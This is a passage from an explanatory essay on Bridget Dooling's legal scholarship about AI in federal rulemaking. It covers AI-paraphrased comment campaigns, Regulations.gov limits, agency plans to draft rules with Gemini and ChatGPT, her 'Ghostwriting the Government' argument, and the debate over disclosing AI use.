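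They predicted that campaigns would use AI to express one idea in many different ways. Agencies group comments by the similarity of their text, and varied wording makes that harder. Staff would have to read more comments individually, which could delay a rule, and some groups might want that delay. The prediction has held up. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on federal rules, reports that campaigns increasingly use paraphrases and LLM rewrites that MinHash, a common way to find near-duplicates, fails to catch. MinHash estimates how many short sequences of words or characters two texts share, and a paraphrase changes those sequences while keeping the argument. Detecting such rewrites reliably remains an open problem.

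Software that tries to detect AI-written text would not solve this. Dooling and Febrizio noted that such tools were not fully reliable and that it was unclear what an agency could do with the results. The APA requires only that the commenter be a person, and a person can submit a machine-drafted comment.

They were more worried about false evidence. The comment study had found little danger in malattributed comments, but many of those only stated a position. AI made it easy to invent a comment with plausible data or a moving personal story. Submitting false information may already be a crime, though the authors knew of no prosecution for false comments.

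If agencies could no longer tell sincere comments from malicious ones, they might start to discount them all, and sincere commenters would lose influence. Dooling and Febrizio called this a "pooling equilibrium", a game theory term for a situation in which honest and dishonest people send the same signals.

The danger is greatest for first-hand accounts. An agency can check a legal argument or a published statistic no matter who sent it, but it often can't check what a commenter claims to have seen. The authors thought this outcome was avoidable, because the APA doesn't allow an agency to dismiss every comment as a possible fake. They also saw the courts as a backstop if an agency relied on invented facts.

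#### Safeguards at Regulations.gov

Another fear was that bots would flood the system until it stopped working. Dooling and Febrizio thought the system was fairly robust. The website used a CAPTCHA, a test that separates people from automated programs. Organizations could submit comments in bulk through an application programming interface (API), but they needed a key that GSA could revoke. The limit was 50 submissions a minute and 500 an hour. GSA also required key holders to certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the comments came from real people.

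These limits did more to protect the website than the people reading the comments. At 500 an hour, someone with one key could submit 12,000 comments a day, or 720,000 over a 60-day comment period. The authors acknowledged that a large number of authentic, substantive and varied comments would break none of the rules, and that the agency would still have to consider them.

GSA has since closed the bulk channel to outside groups, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). An email quoted by Common Dreams exempted only approved uses by federal agencies. *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, 2026) describes a workaround for advocacy groups, in which supporters copy prewritten text and paste it into the website themselves. The closure makes honest campaigns harder to run, but it doesn't stop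 people from submitting AI-written text by hand.

#### AI inside the agency

Dooling and Febrizio also considered how agencies might use the technology. In their example, an LLM would summarize the comments, sort them into categories and group similar ones. Staff would then write a rough outline of the agency's replies, and the LLM would turn the outline into prose in the style of a published rule. An agency could also fine-tune a model by training it further on selected texts. The EPA's air office, for instance, could use its past replies to comments and material on the Clean Air Act. Dooling and Febrizio thought an agency that did this should publish the training material.

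The order of the steps matters because staff decide what to say before the model writes anything, and people who know the subject can check the result. But an outline might contain a full argument or just the words "disagree, costs are reasonable". Given only those words, the model would have to supply the reasoning, much as it would for a member of the public who asked for a comment without giving a reason.

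Dooling and Febrizio then turned to Dooling's work with Potter. Both contractors and AI raise the question of who does the government's "thinking work". They asked whether an LLM would be more biased than a contractor, less biased, or biased in a different way. A model has no contract to renew, but it learns from existing text, so it could reinforce the status quo. They added that it might also help people find new connections, and that the existing ways of writing rules also have biases.

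Dooling and Febrizio left the question open. A month later, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein interviewed them for a Lawfare podcast, *Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio on Robotic Rulemaking* (2023), where they discussed, among other topics, whether agencies might use AI to write regulations. The essay had treated AI drafting as a promising tool that needed care, but Dooling took a much firmer position two years later in *Ghostwriting the Government*.

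## Ohio State and the argument against AI-written regulatory reasons (2023–2026)

Dooling moved to Ohio State's Moritz College of Law in 2023 and is an assistant professor there. She teaches legislation and regulation, administrative law and other regulatory subjects, according to Ohio State. She sits on the editorial board of the Food & Drug Law Journal and recently finished a three-year term on the council of the American Bar Association's administrative law section. AI-written rules were mostly hypothetical when she arrived, but by early 2026 at least one federal department was planning to produce them.

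### Federal plans to draft rules with AI

In April 2025 OMB's director, Russell Vought, told agencies to speed up their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust". It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept much of its structure, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, an article from UCLA's law school. For example, agencies must still follow minimum risk-management practices or stop using the AI. The memorandum did not explicitly call for AI to write regulations.

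The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, went further. In slides dated July 1, 2025, which the Washington Post obtained, it proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations with 7% of the usual human work. One slide included the line "Writing is automated". In her 2026 blog post *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling notes that lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. She thought anyone with a passing knowledge of rulemaking would see that this was absurd.

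In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, cite two more figures from the slides. A person would have 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal to deregulate and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

DOGE has since disbanded, and the mass repeals it promised for the fall of 2025 did not happen. In *Trump Regulatory Policy*, her list of the administration's regulatory documents from 2025, Dooling called the results of its AI effort "far from clear".

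The Transportation Department's plan was more concrete. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that more than 100 employees had watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google Gemini the previous month. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and, according to one employee, described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". Given a topic from the audience, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding regulatory text.

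At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, leaving fewer people to catch mistakes.

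Dooling told ProPublica that producing a lot of words doesn't mean "those words add up to a high-quality government decision". She said it made sense for the department to try the tools, but "with a lot of skepticism". She takes a firmer position in her academic work.

### "Ghostwriting the Government"

Ghostwriting means preparing a text that someone else will issue under their own name. In her article, which appeared in the Marquette Law Review's winter 2026 issue, Dooling applies the idea to legislators, agency heads and judges, all of whom put their names to other people's drafts. For agencies, the argument runs as follows:

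1. An agency that makes a rule has a legal duty to reason about it and to give its reasons.
2. Writing the reasons down is part of the reasoning.
3. An agency that lets an outsider write its reasons therefore skips some of the thinking it owes, and breaches the duty.
4. Editing the outsider's draft does not repair the breach.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "doesn't write", meaning that they had settled on a result but found while drafting that they couldn't justify it. Dooling considers this a normal part of writing, because putting an argument into sentences gives the writer a chance to see what is wrong with it. She argues that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking".

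Tara Aida, a Harvard Law School graduate, makes a similar point in *Ticking the Boxes*. Critics of notice and comment say officials are often attached to a proposal long before the public sees it and don't take comments seriously. Aida replies that even an official who has already decided may have second thoughts while writing a defense. If AI writes the first draft, the official may never have those second thoughts.

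The fourth step is the most demanding. Dooling thinks a busy editor is too likely to accept a draft's framing. An editor who catches bad sentences may still miss an alternative that the draft never mentions. Some agencies have also made it harder to disagree with AI. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, when officials used an AI tool called SweetREX on regulations at the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations.

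#### Why staff may draft and outsiders may not

Dooling treats a rule as the product of the whole agency, so the duty to reason belongs to the agency and its employees can carry it out. Cabinet secretaries don't write their departments' rules, and she doesn't ask them to. If an employee finds while drafting that a justification fails, that counts as the agency finding it, and the employee can raise the problem with the people in charge.

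She classes contractors, lobbyists and AI systems as "outside interests". The label fits contractors well, given her earlier work with Potter on firms that want to keep their contracts and have other clients. It fits AI less well, because a model may reflect its developer's choices but has no obvious stake in a rule on truck brakes. The better reason to exclude AI is that the agency has to do the thinking itself, and a model's output isn't the agency's thinking.

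A line based on employment is also imperfect, since a contractor who has worked in an agency's office for ten years may know more about a rule than an employee who joined last month. But Dooling and Potter objected to such arrangements partly because they weaken the agency's own ability to write rules, which gives the line some support.

#### Judges and legislators

Dooling expected judges to have the strongest duty to put their reasons in writing, and was surprised to find that regulators do. Judges often write opinions, but not necessarily because the law requires them to. Many rely heavily on law clerks, who in some chambers draft all or most of the opinions. In Dooling's view, a judge who signs a clerk's draft may lose the benefit of writing, but a judge's legal duty to write is less clear than an agency's.

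The argument from a duty to reason has much less force against an AI-written bill than against an AI-written preamble. Congress can generally pass a statute without explaining it, and members vote on bills that staff or lobbyists wrote. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* found no regulations that require a human to draft legislative text. An AI-written bill may still be a bad idea for other reasons.

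### Applying the test to a preamble

Suppose the Transportation Department wants bus companies to keep brake-inspection records for three months instead of twelve. An employee gives Gemini the topic and gets back a preamble justifying the change on the grounds that most brake defects appear within weeks, so older records are rarely useful. A lawyer checks the citations and improves the wording, and the department publishes the proposal.

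The claim about defects may well be true, but the department would still fail Dooling's test because nobody there had worked out that reason before the model supplied it. Someone writing the passage from scratch might have asked what investigators need after a crash, when a year of records could show that a company had neglected its buses. The lawyer could think of this too, but nothing in the draft would prompt the question.

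If the staff had written the preamble themselves and used AI only to find other regulations that mention the twelve-month period, there would be no breach. The case is harder if they work out all the reasons in a detailed outline, including the point about crash investigations, and the model turns the outline into prose. Dooling and Febrizio had described roughly that workflow as promising in "Robotic Rulemaking". Dooling now says that agencies should not outsource preambles or regulatory analysis to machines at all, which seems to rule it out.

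Her argument is weaker here, because the agency loses only what its staff would have discovered while turning notes into paragraphs. The judges' experience suggests that this loss can matter, but it matters less when the outline is more complete.

### Use cases and humans in the loop

Dooling's 2026 post criticizes two terms that she thinks make risky plans sound reasonable. One is "use case", which in software engineering describes something that users want a system to do. Dooling cites Ivar Jacobson's 1992 textbook, in which developers ask users what they want and keep checking that they are building it. She asks who the users of a rulemaking system are. Agency staff type the prompts, but the rules are supposed to serve the public. She doubts that anyone in the public asked for Gemini to write safety regulations, so calling this a use case shows only that somebody has proposed it.

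Her list of proposed uses starts modestly, with software that finds regulations citing repealed statutes or looks for signs of fraud in large datasets. It then moves on to sorting public comments by topic, suggesting edits to human-written text, and producing a first draft for people to refine. The last use on the list is having AI write the whole rule, with a cursory review by a person.

She says there are "plenty of good use cases" but doesn't judge each item. Her argument clearly rules out the last two for preambles and analysis, and leaves room for the searches and the fraud detection. Sorting comments is less certain, because an agency must still consider what the comments say. Suggestions on a human draft also seem acceptable in principle, because staff have already done the writing. But a suggestion that supplies a new reason would raise the same problem again.

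The other term is "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks or approves what an automated system produces. Even DOGE promised one. Dooling accepts that people can sometimes keep an automated process on track, but objects that the phrase reduces the person who should be deciding to a checkpoint. She would rather let "algorithms into our loop, not the other way around". This matters in practice because an official who starts with a problem and asks for help decides which questions to ask, instead of mostly deciding whether to object to a finished draft.

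### Could an agency supervise AI like a junior employee?

Ascher thinks agencies can use AI for more of the work than Dooling would allow. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher compares language models to law clerks, junior attorneys and research assistants. Agencies could use the models to review literature, argue against a proposal, and "generate and sharpen prose" for public documents, as long as staff review the output properly.

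Ascher sets fairly strict conditions. An agency should generate no more text than its staff have time to evaluate, and reviewers should see the prompts as well as the results. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, staff should consider asking it more than once. They shouldn't use a model for tasks where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to verify a model's conclusion that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision.

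Ascher also quotes Dooling's line about skipping the writing and concedes that reviewers may become complacent or lose their analytical skills. But these risks exist wherever a senior official relies on a subordinate's work, and agencies already know something about managing them.

This is a serious objection, since agencies have always relied on drafts by junior staff. One reply is that a junior employee thinks while drafting and may come back with doubts. Aida gives the example of a manager who orders a rebuttal of every critical comment. An employee might suspect that a critic is right, but a model is more likely to write the rebuttals. That difference could shrink, because developers can train models to raise objections, and Ascher recommends instructing models to do so. Dooling's other reply, that the employee belongs to the agency and the model doesn't, would still hold if models improved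 in this way.

Dooling and Ascher agree on the most aggressive plans, because Ascher's conditions would also rule out DOGE's 12-minute reviews. Ascher's verification test may also bring their positions on preambles closer. Staff can check a paragraph that explains a reason they already hold, but to check whether a full AI-written preamble has considered the right alternatives, they would have to do much of the analysis themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about short passages and first drafts, where careful review seems feasible and Dooling's rule looks stricter than necessary.

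### Does the law require agencies to write their own reasons?

A more legal objection is that an agency has to adopt its reasons but doesn't have to write them. Courts generally don't ask who wrote the explanation they are reviewing. Dooling's position also depends partly on adoption, since a secretary who signs a rule has usually written none of it. She therefore has to explain why an agency can adopt an employee's reasoning but not a contractor's or a model's.

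A court decision from May 2026 gives the objection some support. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), Ascher describes how two DOGE staffers gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged, for example, a whaling museum that wanted to be "inclusive". The staffers relied on its answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants.

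When the grantees sued, the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's output. The court held that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were the government's own. It found the cancellations unconstitutional.

The court was deciding who was responsible for discrimination under the Constitution, not whether anyone had reasoned well enough to satisfy the APA. Even if the government is responsible for a machine's bad reasons, it may not be able to claim good ones as its own under the APA. People can be responsible for a document they signed without reading, so a signature doesn't show that the signer thought about it.

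The APA does require some thought, because an agency may issue a rule only "after consideration" of the relevant material. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice has abandoned its duties to deliberate and explain. They add that an agency should justify its use of a model, including how it wrote the prompts and checked the results, much as courts already expect when agencies use mathematical models.

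That supports Dooling's objection to rubber-stamping AI drafts, but not her whole argument. An official who spends two weeks testing an AI draft against the evidence has considered the matter in any ordinary sense. Ascher and Lewis leave such cases open, and none of the decisions they cite forbids an agency to adopt a preamble that someone else wrote. Current law supports a duty to consider more firmly than a duty to write, so Dooling's rule against editing outsiders' drafts looks more like a proposed extension of the law than a description of it.

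### What better models would change

Dooling makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an agency has a duty to do the reasoning itself, which it breaches by having a machine write the reasons. The second is that AI systems "are not capable of making values-laden policy decisions".

The first doesn't depend on how good the model is. On this view, an agency that publishes an excellent AI-written preamble still hasn't done its reasoning, just as a student who buys an excellent term paper hasn't done the assignment. The claim does assume that people think better when they write than when they edit, which researchers could test. If officials who edited AI drafts caught as many flaws as officials who wrote their own, the ban on editing would lose much of its support. Better models might strengthen the case for the ban, because a polished draft is harder to question.

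Progress in AI is more likely to undermine the claim about capability. Aida expects that AI will eventually outdo people at some complex predictions, such as which drugs regulators should ban as too dangerous. That decision also requires somebody to judge how much risk is acceptable in return for a drug's benefits. Models can already produce arguments about such trade-offs, so a flat statement that they can't may look wrong as they improve. If Dooling means that a model has no authority to choose for the public, better performance wouldn't refute her, but her claim would then be about who should decide and would add little to the argument from duty.

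### "Outside Helpers" and the problem of proof

Even if courts accepted all of this, someone would have to show that an agency had used AI improperly. Dooling addresses that problem in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, forthcoming in Theoretical Inquiries in Law. Legal Theory Blog posted the abstract on September 30, 2026.

To challenge a rule on these grounds, a litigant needs to know that AI drafted it. Dooling writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected. Under the presumption of regularity, courts also assume that officials followed proper procedure unless there is evidence that they did not, and in an APA case they normally look only at the record the agency put together. To overcome the presumption, a challenger needs evidence that is mostly in the agency's hands.

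The public has never known which employees worked on a given rule, or whether an outside group supplied some of the language. Dooling thinks this secrecy might have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI "undermines it completely". That claim is too strong to apply to every agency and every rule, but a court can no longer infer from a long, fluent preamble that officials spent much time on it.

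Ascher has tried asking for the information. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment that Governing for Impact filed on an OPM proposal to make it easier to dismiss career officials in policy roles. The group asked whether OPM had used AI in the rulemaking and, if so, which product it used, what prompts staff entered, what output they got, how they used and checked it, and whether anyone outside the agency was involved.

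The legal basis is that courts have long read the APA to require agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal and the assumptions built into any computer model they use. Congress also requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI use cases, but these don't show what happened in a particular rulemaking. Ascher admits that the APA's disclosure rules may not cover every use of AI. Even where they don't, an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure.

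That may not help a challenger much. OPM received 40,500 comments on the proposal and issued its final rule in February 2026. In *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), it said it had not addressed several comments that were vague, incomplete or beyond the scope of the changes. An agency that didn't want to discuss its drafting tools could try to treat questions about them as beyond the scope.

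Aida would make disclosure mandatory, perhaps including the prompts and models. The prompts would be the most useful part for Dooling's test because they would show whether the staff gave the model their reasons or only a topic. A statement like "We used AI in drafting" could describe a grammar check or the writing of an entire preamble.
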